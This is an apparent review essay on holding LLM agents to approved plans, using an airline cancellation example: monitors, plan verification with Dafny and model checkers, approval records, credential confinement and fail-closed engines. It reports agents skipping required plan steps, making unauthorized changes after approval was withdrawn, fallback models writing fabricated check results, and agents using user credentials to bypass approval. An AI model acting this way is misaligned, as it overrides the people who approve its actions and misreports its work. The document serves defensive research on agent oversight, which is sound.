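Rules for a monitor can be shorter because they don't describe the whole procedure, but they can interact in ways their author did not intend. Kamath and colleagues warn about this when several "before" rules form a chain. Suppose the airline wants the agent to look up the booking, check the flown status and then cancel. One rule might require the lookup before the check, and another the check before the cancellation. Together they enforce the right order, but they also stop the agent from checking the flown status without a lookup, even for a customer who only wants to know whether a flight has left.

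When a model writes the procedure, a reliable engine repeats the model's mistakes on every run. Parmar's engine does not save a blueprint with structural errors, and it warns about tools it cannot find. Neither test checks for compliance with the airline's policy, so if the model leaves out the flown-status check, every replay leaves it out too. The security of a required step also depends on how the code containing it can be changed. Qi and colleagues let a model rewrite parts of its own program, and the system adopts a new version only if it passes the existing tests. This is a stronger safeguard than Parmar's, but a version without the check would still pass if no test covered it.

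### Are fixed programs too brittle?

Critics of fixed programs usually object that someone has to foresee every case. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) argues that rigid code cannot cope with new exceptions or changing priorities. Suppose the airline's program asks a customer to approve the cancellation and the customer replies, "Would it be cheaper to move to Thursday?" A program that expects "yes" or "no" has no branch for this reply. An agent under a monitor can look up Thursday's fares, answer the question and return to the cancellation, because no rule forbids these steps.

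Qiu and colleagues ran into a similar limit in a system that sorts crash reports from an Android app. Their program had no procedure for one type of crash, so the engine reported that it had no handler and stopped. This avoided a made-up diagnosis, but the crash still needed a person's attention.

Qi and colleagues reply that the program fixes only the structure and leaves the model free within each step. A step can call functions that contain further model calls, so the course of a run can depend on what the model finds. The program can also ask the model which stage should come next and branch on the answer. Even an open-ended job such as searching code for security flaws can run as a loop in which the model picks each move and the program limits the number of moves. In the airline's case, the approval step could be a short conversation in which the model answers questions until the customer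 presses a button.

This reply works only if the model cannot take the protected action during the free step. Qi and colleagues say that the model may use any tool inside a step. If those tools include the cancellation function, the model could cancel in the middle of the approval conversation, regardless of the order of the surrounding steps. The program therefore has to restrict the tools in each step, much as a state machine does.

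The reply also doesn't cover tasks whose structure nobody knows beforehand. Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended research may go better with the model in charge, and Qiu and colleagues recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended or fast-changing problems.

A business can enforce a fixed procedure only where a mistake would be serious and leave the rest of the conversation to the model. Qiu and colleagues let developers combine several operations into a single tool, mainly so that the model has fewer decisions to make. The airline could use the same method to enforce its cancellation procedure. The model would talk freely with the customer and look up whatever it needed, but its only way to cancel would be a combined tool whose code runs the flown-status check, asks the customer, cancels and reads the record back.

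### When a check keeps failing

The service that checks whether a flight has been flown will eventually be down when a customer wants to cancel. An engine that fails closed blocks the cancellation until it can complete the check, while one that fails open lets the cancellation run without it. This choice determines whether the step is really required, but it is often made in a default setting or a retry limit, far from the rule that requires the step.

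Agent-C fails closed, so after its last attempt the model gets an error message and the forbidden call never runs. The call should also be blocked if the Z3 solver exceeds its two-minute time limit, because the algorithm accepts a call only when Z3 confirms that the formulas are satisfiable. The Source Code Agent also stops when a required result is missing. Qiu and colleagues removed some of these checks in controlled runs. Without one of them, the workflow passed an empty result to the model, which invented a memory leak to explain it.

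Parmar's engine lets the operator choose what happens when a step fails. The "abort" setting ends the run at the first failure, while "continue" logs the error, skips the step and proceeds. Skipping makes sense for his cluster job, where one missing entry does little harm and the next run can supply it. In the cancellation blueprint, "continue" would let the engine cancel even if the flown-status check had timed out.

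In RunAgent, built by Srivastava and colleagues, a fallback can undo otherwise careful checking. RunAgent executes plans written in ordinary English with a few keywords for conditions, jumps and loops. Before the run, a model derives a list of constraints from the task. After a step that could affect them, one model call assesses whether the output violates a constraint, and a second call judges that assessment. If the output fails, RunAgent retries the step with an explanation of the error. But once it reaches the retry limit, a fallback model performs the step by writing a response, and the run continues without further checks.

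The fallback is meant to let every plan run to the end. That was reasonable for the scheduling, travel-planning and mathematics problems on which Srivastava and colleagues tested it, where the worst outcome was a wrong answer. In the airline's case, the flown-status service fails repeatedly, and the fallback model writes that no flights have been flown. RunAgent saves this text as the step's output, so the record appears to contain a successful check that never took place, and later steps rely on that result. To prevent this, an engine should note where each result came from and accept a flown status only from the airline's own system.

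Failing closed also has a drawback, because an outage of the flown-status service would stop every cancellation, including those of customers close to a refund deadline. The airline can reduce the harm by passing blocked cases to staff who can check the flights another way. The rule still holds, but the agent no longer completes the task by itself.

If the read-back fails after the cancellation has run, the engine can tell the customer that the outcome is unconfirmed and keep trying to read the record. It should not simply repeat the cancellation, because a lost reply does not mean the first attempt failed, and a second attempt might issue a second refund. Parmar's cluster job avoids this problem by using database operations that create no duplicates when repeated. An airline whose cancellation tool lacks this property has to find out what happened to the first request before it sends another.

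## How a whole plan is checked and approved before anything runs

Whole-plan approval is meant to catch bad combinations of steps, such as giving up a customer's seat before finding another. The reviewer, which may be a program or a person, must check that the plan follows the rules and does what the customer asked. Programs are good at checking rules but poor at judging whether a plan matches the customer's request.

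### What the plan has to spell out

Agents' plans range from a numbered list in ordinary language to structured data or a graph of dependent steps, as Del Rosario and colleagues describe. A numbered list for the airline's cancellation might read:

```
1. Look up the reservation.
2. Make sure it can be cancelled.
3. Cancel it and tell the customer.
```

A reviewer would find little to object to in this list because it postpones every important decision. It doesn't specify the checks in step 2 or what the agent should do if one fails. A plan needs typed steps, conditions on its branches, named data flows and declared side effects (the changes each call makes to data or to the world) before it can be reviewed as a whole.

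| Part of the plan | To-do list | Reviewable plan | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed steps | "Make sure it can be cancelled" | A call to a named tool, with the kind of value each argument must have | A missing check or an invalid argument |
| Branches with conditions | None | Cancel if the booking is at most 24 hours old, otherwise refuse | A case that no branch covers |
| Named data flows | "Cancel it" | The same reservation number goes to the flown-status check and the cancellation | Checking one booking and cancelling another |
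| Declared side effects | None | The call changes this reservation and no other | A step that changes more than the task needs |

*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. The model writes a plan with a single deletion step. The step is described as deleting those two files, but its argument is `*.txt`, which matches every text file in the folder. A person who read only the description would approve the plan, and so would a program that required only that the two files be gone at the end. To reject the plan, the program needs what logicians call a frame condition, which here requires all other files to stay as they were.

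Meijer's plans are structured data in which each step names its tool, arguments, result and next step. Software can turn them into a readable explanation in which each phrase corresponds to a tool call, so that the user reviews the same plan the engine runs. As the deletion example shows, the explanation has to include the arguments themselves, not just the model's description of them.

### A cancellation plan that omits a check

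Soteria, developed by He and colleagues at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, includes a small language for plans. A plan in this language is a guarded transition system, a graph of stages joined by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action, such as a tool call. The plan can take a transition only if its guard, a condition on the data collected so far, is true. Every path ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the agent cannot safely go on.

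One of their examples is a faulty plan for cancelling a reservation. In simplified notation, it reads:

```
LOOKUP        booking = get_reservation(id)             -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hours = hours_between(booking.time, now)  -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hours <= 24                            -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                                 -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     cancel(id, reason)                        -> DONE

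DONE: accepting        NOT_PERMITTED: halting
```

The plan follows the rule that customers may cancel only within 24 hours of booking, but it omits an easily overlooked step, which is to check whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

Soteria checks a plan against two sets of requirements. Tool contracts apply to single calls and set a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. A payment tool's contract, for example, might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. Policy rules are logical formulas that apply to the whole sequence of calls. The flown-status rule allows a cancellation only after a flown-status check on the same reservation has returned "true", meaning that no flight has been flown. A monitor tests such a rule on one trace during a run. Before the run there is no trace, so Soteria has to show that the rule holds for every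 trace the plan could produce. It does this in three tests using Dafny, a program verifier that tries to prove statements about a program for all possible inputs.

**Contracts.** Soteria works through the plan from the start and carries forward everything guaranteed to be true at each stage. At DO_CANCEL, for instance, these facts include the postconditions of the earlier calls and the guard condition that hours is at most 24. Dafny must then prove that these facts imply the cancellation tool's precondition.

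The **progress** test requires that every stage before the end be reachable and that at least one guard be true at every branch. The faulty plan passes at CHECK_RULES because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would have failed, because a booking exactly 24 hours old would have left the agent with no permitted move.

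To check **policy compliance**, Soteria adds bookkeeping that exists only in the proof. It numbers the steps, logs calls to each tool named in a rule, and records which results contributed to each variable. At the end of every path, Dafny must prove that each entry in the cancellation log has an earlier entry in the flown-status log for the same reservation, with the result "true". On the path through DO_CANCEL, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-status log is empty, so the proof fails. Soteria then rejects the plan and reports which rule the plan broke. The corrected plan has an extra stage, CHECK_FLOWN, immediately after the lookup.

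The record of which results fed each variable makes it possible to set rules about where data comes from. One rule requires a refund amount to come from a lookup of the reservation. A plan that took the amount from anywhere else would fail, even if the amount looked plausible. The proof covers complete paths, so the same method can also find a missing read-back.

Some steps need judgment, such as choosing a suitable flight from a list of search results. The plan can give this work to a language model and state a condition that the answer must meet, such as each chosen flight having enough seats. Dafny assumes the answer meets this condition when it checks the plan, and the engine tests the actual answer during the run. The proof also assumes that tools meet their contracts. If a tool returns a result that breaks its postcondition, Soteria aborts the run because the proof no longer applies.

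### Repairing rejected plans

When a plan fails a check, Soteria sends the error report back to the model that wrote it, along with prepared advice for that type of error. The model can retry up to eight times. Errors such as a line that isn't valid in the plan language are easy to fix this way, but policy violations are harder because the model may have to redesign the plan.

To reduce redesigns, He and colleagues prepared a library of sub-plans that had already passed the checks. Each sub-plan covers one standard procedure, such as a cancellation or a refund, and has its own contract. For the request "cancel my reservation and refund me", the planner only has to connect two sub-plans and specify what happens if either one halts. Dafny relies on the sub-plans' contracts and doesn't recheck their internal steps.

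He and colleagues tested the library on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini as the planner. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed within the eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The share that passed at the first attempt rose from 23% to 49%, and the median plan shrank from 11 stages to 8. Most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, whereas planners without the library kept breaking policy rules across retries. The test covered only one small model in one domain, and a stronger planner might gain less. Whatever the model, the library also lets the airline's staff inspect the cancellation procedure once instead of reading a new version for every customer.

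If no attempt passes every test, Soteria runs the plan that came closest. It adds warnings to the agent's prompt about the rules it could not verify, and a runtime monitor still checks each call. Soteria therefore fails open on the plan, though it still fails closed on each action. This is adequate for the flown-status rule, which the monitor can enforce by itself. It is weaker protection for the read-back, because the monitor may not detect that the read-back is missing until the end of the run. An operator who wants to require approval of the whole plan before the agent acts would need a stricter mode, which runs only fully verified plans.

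### What no check can know in advance

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks plans with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. The method builds on CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, in which a model that receives only trusted input writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeLoT converts this program into a state machine and passes it to the model checker, nuXmv. If the plan can break a rule, nuXmv returns a counterexample, a specific path that leads to the violation. CaMeLoT translates the path into ordinary language and prompts the planner to repair the plan.

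Nikolaou and colleagues' main example is an agent that handles alerts for a computer-security team. The agent needs the team's approval before it cuts a machine off from the network, and it must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The researchers wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, including one that skipped the approval and one that left a ticket open. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL's checks, which look at one call at a time, caught one. This gap was expected because the researchers had picked rules that such checks cannot easily express.

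Soteria analyzes the conditions on branches, so it can prove that a plan cancels only bookings less than a day old, but it rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier stage. CaMeLoT accepts loops but ignores the conditions and treats every branch as possible, so it may reject a safe plan because of a path the agent could never take.

Both methods are also limited by facts that can't be known until the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies as checks on the plan. Others depended on conditions at the time of the call, such as who had access to a shared file. Likewise, in the airline case, a proof can establish that before cancelling, the agent will ask whether any flight has been flown, but not what the answer will be.

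A plan can also pass the checks without doing what the user asked. In a trial on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, there were 22 for which this happened under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT. Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger planners to reduce this number. They also tried to turn the request itself into formulas that a program could check. A model reads the request and picks from a fixed set of requirement types, such as "this action must happen" or "this action may happen only after that one", and ordinary code converts its choices into formulas. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of the 97 tasks.

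### What a person has to see

Only the user knows some of the missing information. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that even a perfect model could not recover it from the request. For example, whether an agent may safely delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how the owner works. In the airline's case, a customer with two bookings to Chicago may say "cancel my Chicago trip". A plan that cancels the wrong booking can satisfy every contract and policy rule, but the customer would spot the mistake immediately if the plan showed the dates.

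A person is much less reliable at finding an omission deep in a branching plan. If a plan has a dozen routes to a cancellation and one lacks the flown-status check, a reader has to trace all twelve to find it. Dafny checks all twelve every time, so it makes sense to run it first and give the person only the plans that pass.

The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) runs experiments in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments and carries them out on an instrument. Before a scientist sees the agent's plan, a program checks that the instrument can run the proposed method. The scientist then sees an approval card showing the samples the agent may use, the objective as the agent understood it, the budget and the method. After approval, the agent submits experiments without asking again, and a program checks each submission against the approved terms.

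The scientist approves limits more than a list of steps. This suits work in which each result determines the next experiment, so nobody could write out all the branches beforehand. But the scientist also accepts any sequence of experiments within those limits, including a wasteful one.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, propose four principles for what a reviewer should see. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a report from the raw invoices, then asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from. The approval display should therefore quote the user's original restriction, show the exact tool, file and recipient, state the combined effect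 of the steps, and link that statement to the evidence for it. In an experiment with 80 people, reviewers approved 24% of unsafe requests with such a display and 55% with a conventional prompt.

Hossain and colleagues designed this display for single actions in the middle of a run, but a reviewer of whole plans needs the same information. For the customer who wants a later flight, the display could read: "You asked to move to a later flight. This plan cancels your current seat before it looks for another. If it finds none, you will have no flight." Software should derive that statement from the plan's structure, because a planner summarizing its own plan might leave out a problem it had overlooked.

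### Approve, edit or reject

The documentation from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, defines these choices for a single tool call. Approving runs the call as proposed, editing changes its arguments first, and rejecting skips it and returns feedback to the agent. For a whole plan, rejection is the simplest of the three. In the laboratory system, a rejected plan remains a draft, and the agent can revise it and ask for approval again.

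Editing a plan is riskier than editing a single call, because later steps may depend on the part that changes. A reviewer in a hurry might delete the flown-status check as an unnecessary delay, or remove a lookup whose result a later step uses. The engine should therefore repeat its checks on an edited plan before running it. Hossain and colleagues similarly require the engine to check a single action again if its arguments change after review.

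Reviewers can also comment on a plan and let the agent rewrite it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends commenting on specific weaknesses, such as a step that is too broad, until the important uncertainties are gone. It also notes that users who accept a plan in Claude Code choose at the same time how closely to supervise the agent as it carries out the plan. One option lets the user review every edit, while others let the agent continue with fewer interruptions. A user who thinks only about the plan's steps could give the agent more freedom than intended.

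### A separate verifier

Designs that plan first and act afterwards often use a component other than the planner to check the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues call this component the verifier, and it can be a person, a second language model or a program that analyses the plan. Another component, the refiner, corrects the problems the verifier finds. In Soteria, Dafny is the verifier and the planner is also the refiner.

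Unlike Dafny, a second language model can compare the plan with the customer's request in ordinary language, but its verdict is only a model's judgment. Del Rosario and colleagues advise giving it a different prompt, role or underlying model from the planner's, to make it less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. For medicine, finance and industrial control, they recommend that an expert review the plan before the agent acts. Models can write plans that are "convincingly wrong", and supervising each step carefully will not fix a plan whose basic assumption is false.

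Tool descriptions can also compromise a plan, because the tools' developers write them and a malicious developer could use one to add a step. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits planning in two. The system first writes an abstract plan from the user's request, without reading the descriptions of installed apps. It then chooses an app for each step, and a program checks the resulting concrete plan against rules about where information may go. A user who approved only the abstract plan would know that the agent would book a flight, but not which company's app would receive the passport number.

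### Are the formal rules right?

Proving that a plan obeys formulas is of limited use if the formulas misstate the policy. This is the main objection to checking plans by program, and He and colleagues' account of writing their rules gives it some support. A language model drafted the contracts and formulas. The researchers then checked them by hand and went through each policy clause by clause, to make sure that every rule about changing data had a formula wherever tool calls could reveal a violation. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for a set of office and computing tasks. The review did not catch the wrong and missing rules that they later fixed. They found these only when they audited the results of the agents' runs. An airline that relied on a similar review would probably find some of its mistakes after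 its system was in use.

The published formulas still don't match the policies in some places. The airline pays compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. As printed, one formula requires the amount to be either $100 or $50 per passenger, and another requires the flight to have been cancelled or delayed. No formula makes the amount depend on which of these happened, so a plan to pay $100 per passenger for a delay would satisfy both requirements.

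Another formula is too strict. It is meant to stop an agent from deleting data files with the command `rm`, but it forbids any command that contains both the letters "rm" and an ending such as ".csv". Taken literally, it would block the harmless command `python transform.py data.csv`, because "transform" contains "rm".

Other requirements have no formula. None of the 24 airline rules requires the agent to get the customer's approval before cancelling, because approval happens in conversation and the formulas cover only tool calls. He and colleagues report no violations in Soteria's runs, meaning no violations of these formulas.

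Programs can find some faulty rules. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls and compares each draft rule with the list of tools and their arguments. The comparison takes milliseconds and uses no language model. It repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. Without one of its tests, the agent would have needed the user's approval to check a flight's status. But the comparison doesn't check rules against the policy's text, so it misses well-formed rules with the wrong meaning.

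Nikolaou and colleagues also found that the required actions can be wrong even when a formula is valid. When four models wrote formulas directly, the number of tasks with no malformed or invented terms ranged from 12 of 97 for GPT-4.1 nano to 96 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the researchers' fixed set of requirement types, the formulas for all 97 tasks were valid, but the required actions were exactly right for only 85.

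The objection applies equally to a runtime monitor, which depends on the same formulas, so it is no reason to prefer monitoring to checking plans. Formal rules also have an advantage over prompt instructions, because a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer every time and one correction fixes all later runs. The greater danger is that a reviewer sees the word "verified" and stops checking, a problem that Dantas and colleagues call false assurance. An approval screen could reduce this danger by listing the policy clauses that no formula covers. For the airline, the list would include the customer's approval, and the reviewer could check whether the plan asks for it.

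## How execution is held to the approved plan

Suppose the airline's customer approves a plan to check the flown status, cancel one reservation and read the record back. The approval has no effect if the engine then runs whatever the model proposes. The engine has to check each action just before it runs and refuse any that differs from what the customer approved.

An execution engine can't rely on the model to keep to the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which agents fixed software bugs. The standard prompt gave the agents four steps to follow: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. No engine enforced these steps. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely of the four models. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations but did not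 end them.

Commercial products have had the same weakness. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed.

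### How approval and action come apart

| What differs | Airline example | What the engine must compare |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The customer approves cancelling one booking, and the model sends the number of another | The tool and its exact arguments |
| Outside state | The customer takes the first flight after approving | The facts behind the approval, read again |
| Branch | The run reaches the cancellation by a route with no approval step | The steps taken and the steps planned |
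| Plan | The model revises the plan after approval | The version of the plan |
| Use | A retry pays an approved refund twice | Whether the approval is already spent |

An engine can catch changed arguments by requiring a permit for each exact call. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorizing agents' actions, each permit specifies the operation and its arguments, and it expires when the engine sends the call. It expires even if the tool fails, so a harmless task may have to go back to the reviewer after a network error.

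Comparing the raw text of calls would also block a call that differs from the approved one only in wording. *Faramesh* (2026) describes an engine that first converts each proposal into a standard form. "Deploy the payments service to production" then matches two structured requests that word the same deployment differently, while any change of meaning requires a new decision. The conversion has to be accurate, or the engine could treat two different actions as the same.

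*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that ties an approval to the current state of the task, the plan revision, the policy, an expiry time and a single execution. In the paper's example, an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, and someone then puts the vendor on a blocklist. The old approval no longer authorizes the call, even though the call and its arguments are the same. EffectMatch also marks the approval as used before the action starts, so a second worker or a retry cannot reuse it.

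An approved call can also do more than the reviewer expected. In another version of the invoice example, the update sets off a database trigger that inserts a notification nobody approved. EffectMatch runs the command in a transaction it can undo, lists every resulting change and compares the list with the approved one. It finds the extra notification and reverses both the update and the notification. On 206 public business tasks, it let every clean execution through and prevented all the incorrect commits that Zhang and colleagues tested. This method needs a backend that can hold changes for inspection. If an outside service has already taken a payment, EffectMatch can only stop later steps from treating an unapproved result as a success.

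### Guarded Commits, step by step

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for irreversible actions that depend on human approval. In its main example, a coding agent proposes a change to a software project, and the irreversible action is merging that change into the project's protected branch.

1. When the run begins, a component called the transaction manager fixes the version of the approval policy. It also fixes which earlier decisions the run may consult. These decisions are in a ledger to which the system can add entries but whose existing entries it cannot alter.
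2. A program validates the plan, which is a graph without loops. The graph marks the irreversible action and the gates where someone must approve it.
3. The reviewer sees a fixed bundle of evidence, such as the proposed change and the test results, and then approves, edits or rejects the change. The system adds an approval record to the ledger with the reviewer's identity, the policy version, the evidence and a hash of the approved change. A hash is a short code computed from the content, so even a small alteration gives a different code.
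4. The engine records the path, meaning the planned steps and connections that the run actually went through. The model never supplies this record.
5. Just before the merge, the commit adapter, which is the component that performs the irreversible action, checks four conditions.

The first condition is **path coverage**. The recorded path must be one that the plan allows, and it must contain a completed approval of the type required on that path. An approval from another branch does not count.

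The second is **policy and ledger state**. The decision must be based on the policy version and ledger entries that the manager fixed at the start.

The third is **identity of the object**. The hash of the change that the adapter is about to merge must equal the hash in the approval record. If the reviewer edited the change, the record holds separate hashes for the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter may merge only the result.

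The fourth is **a valid source for the decision**. A decision that came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, instead of a new review, must meet extra requirements.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the merge. A log entry reading "Alice approved" would not be enough, because it doesn't identify the change, the policy or the path that her approval covered. If all four conditions hold but the merge request fails for technical reasons, the adapter retries it with a key derived from the approval record. A service that recognises such keys can avoid merging twice. The reviewer does not have to approve again, whereas with a permit in *Agenra* they would.

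The conditions show that a valid decision covers the action, but not that the decision was right. They also don't require the adapter to reread facts outside the workflow, so they would not by themselves detect that a vendor was added to a blocklist after approval.

### When one gate is enough

Suppose the airline's plan lets the customer choose between a card refund and travel credit before approving the cancellation:

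```
LOOK_UP         -> CARD_REFUND  or  TRAVEL_CREDIT
CARD_REFUND     -> CUSTOMER_OK
TRAVEL_CREDIT   -> CUSTOMER_OK
CUSTOMER_OK     -> CANCEL
```

Both routes to CANCEL pass through CUSTOMER_OK, so this one gate covers them. In graph theory, the gate is said to dominate the action.

Now suppose the airline also cancels bookings that it suspects are fraudulent, and its policy requires a supervisor to approve those:

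```
LOOK_UP         customer's request -> CUSTOMER_OK
                suspected fraud    -> SUPERVISOR_OK
CUSTOMER_OK     -> CANCEL
SUPERVISOR_OK   -> CANCEL
```

Each route has the gate it needs, although neither gate is on every route. An engine that checked only whether an approval existed could accept a customer's approval on the fraud branch. The adapter in Guarded Commits would not accept it, because the adapter uses the recorded path to determine which kind of approval the run needs.

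If a developer adds a third branch from LOOK_UP straight to CANCEL, the validator rejects the plan before the run. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their validator on 999 synthetic plans, some with missing gates, gates of the wrong kind or gates covering only some routes, and it made no errors. This shows that the algorithm finds the faults they planted, but not that real plans include every route. Before validating a plan with retry loops, the system has to write out the repetitions as a finite graph.

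### Who holds the key

These checks, like any others in the engine, work only if the agent has no other way to take the action. Guarded Commits therefore requires credential confinement, which means only the adapter holds the password, token or key that authorizes the irreversible action.

Before agents, the person who approved a merge usually also held the login used to carry it out. Now the agent's process may hold the login while a person reviews the change elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network, but typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials. An agent on such a system can send the merge request itself. The service receives a valid login and merges the change, whether or not there is an approval record.

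*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes agents' credentials as usually broad in scope and easy to copy out of the system. Bindschaedler and colleagues list three remedies. The transaction manager can issue the adapter a short-lived token for one action on one approved object. A network barrier can block the agent from the service and allow access only to a proxy that checks requests. Or the operating system can hide the credential from the agent's tools and offer them a single function that requests the action. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies the same principle to computing infrastructure by giving no agent a standing credential for making changes.

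The agent may still need a weaker credential for harmless work, such as reading the project's files. Separating those permissions takes effort, and some services may not divide permissions in a way that fits.

### Strict and advisory execution

An engine can confine the agent to the planned steps or use the plan as a guide. Soteria (He et al.) is built to do either.

In strict mode, the engine runs only the transitions available at the current stage of a fully verified plan. Suppose a run has reached the flown-status check, and the model proposes the cancellation instead. The engine blocks the call and returns a list of available actions. The model then runs the check, and the plan moves to its next stage. Once the plan is complete, the engine ignores any further tool calls.

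In advisory mode, the engine shows the model a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. For example, if a booking is 26 hours old, the engine removes the branch for bookings made in the last 24 hours. The model may still call any tool, and a runtime monitor blocks only calls that break a rule.

Both modes can enforce the airline's rules, but only strict mode holds the model to the plan the customer approved. Suppose the customer approves a plan that only cancels a booking. In advisory mode, the model could also buy a replacement ticket if no rule forbids it. Strict mode would block the purchase because no transition in the plan allows it.

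An engine could require only data-changing calls to follow the plan and leave ordinary lookups to the monitor. This would allow harmless detours, such as looking up a second reservation, although lookups that expose private information might need the stricter treatment too. He and colleagues ran their main benchmark tests in advisory mode, so their results do not show how many tasks strict mode would leave unfinished.

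In the bug-fixing runs, Liu and colleagues found that agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Adding sensible steps early in the plan could also lower the success rate when they did not fit the way the model usually worked. Those agents were free to depart from the plan. A strict engine would prevent that, so a bad plan could do even more damage.

### When facts change after approval

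Approval and execution can be minutes or days apart. LangChain's approval component matches decisions to waiting calls by their position in a list, and the agent toolkit OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Santos-Grueiro found that neither rereads the approval policy or the outside state when the tool runs.

He also tested whether models notice such changes on their own. Five models worked through 18 tasks on local services. The prompt allowed them to change data only while the approval for that change, and the conditions behind the approval, still held. During each test, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Without a notice, most runs finished with an unauthorized change, including 25 of 36 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 of 36 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. With a timely notice, those counts fell to 1 and 0. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and the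 much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, still made 10 and 15 unauthorized changes.

Telling the agent about changes therefore helps, but the engine still needs its own check. Santos-Grueiro puts this check in the same indivisible operation as the write, so nothing can change between them. In runs where nothing had changed, the check refused no writes. When different services hold the approval and the data, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that soon expires. Withdrawing approval before then may not stop the write, because the reservation stays valid until it expires.

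*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that control physical devices. Its system treats an authorization as valid only for the state it captured, so a later change calls for a new check or for protection in the device's own software. In one simulated task, a household robot opens a cabinet to put an object inside, but the cabinet closes again before the robot can place it. The system refuses the placement and lets the agent revise its plan to reopen the cabinet first. The revised plan keeps the record of earlier steps and what remains of the action limits, so an agent can't reset those limits by writing a new plan. The agent recovered in all three test runs of this kind, reopening the cabinet once in each.

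Missing information is harder to handle than a known change. In three other runs, the robot placed the object, but the system never received evidence that it had. The system blocked all four attempts to repeat the placement, because the object might already have been in place. It also did not allow the agents to close the cabinet. The agents stopped with the object in place and the cabinet open, so three harmless tasks failed.

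The checks did not stop agents from completing tasks when recovery was possible. Across five agent frameworks, Li and colleagues ran 50 simulated tasks with a fault that the policy allowed the agent to overcome. The agents completed all 50 with or without the checks.

### When the plan no longer fits

Sometimes the check correctly refuses an action, and the approved plan cannot continue as expected. For example, if the airline's refund service stops accepting the customer's card, the engine has four options.

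| Response | What happens | Cost to a harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent hands the case to staff | The agent doesn't finish the task |
| Take an approved branch | The plan already allows travel credit instead | Little delay, but someone had to foresee the problem |
| Seek approval of the change | The customer decides whether to accept travel credit | A wait, and no progress if the customer has left |
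| Start again | The agent writes a new plan, and the customer reviews it | Repeated planning and review, with earlier actions perhaps irreversible |

When the engine refuses a step, switching to an approved branch of the plan is usually the easiest way to continue. In a coding test by Santos-Grueiro, agents had approval to publish a bug fix to a live system, but the owner withdrew that approval without notice. The instructions also allowed the agents to publish to a staging system, which is used for trials before release. In 11 of 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent published to staging after the engine refused the live release, so work could continue without the fix reaching the live system.

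Agents are less reliable when they have to find the permitted route themselves. Each model had 42 service cases in which the agent could recover by renewing a condition, finishing a required step or correcting the request. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered in 30 of them, Claude Fable 5 in 29, Gemma in 27, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in 9. For Claude Fable 5, 13 runs in which its provider refused a request count as failures.

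To choose between changing the plan and starting again, an engine can weigh the quality of the new plan against the disruption it causes. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, models this choice mathematically. In slightly simplified notation, repairing the old plan is better than writing a new one when

σ (Dₙ − Dᵣ) > Δ + cᵣ − cₙ.

Here Dₙ and Dᵣ are the numbers of steps that a new plan and a repaired plan change, and cₙ and cᵣ are the costs of producing them. Δ is how much more the new plan is worth, and σ is what each changed step costs the people who rely on the old plan, including those who approved it. Suppose a new travel plan changes seven steps, a repaired plan changes one, and the new plan is worth $30 more. If both cost the same to produce, repair is better when σ is above $5.

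Language models can easily make new plans, but each new plan still takes up a customer's attention. Tewari shows that if replanning takes no resources, the only reason to keep a worse plan is that other people or systems depend on it. Tewari's model is theoretical, and an operator would have to estimate σ, for instance from the time reviewers spend on each change.

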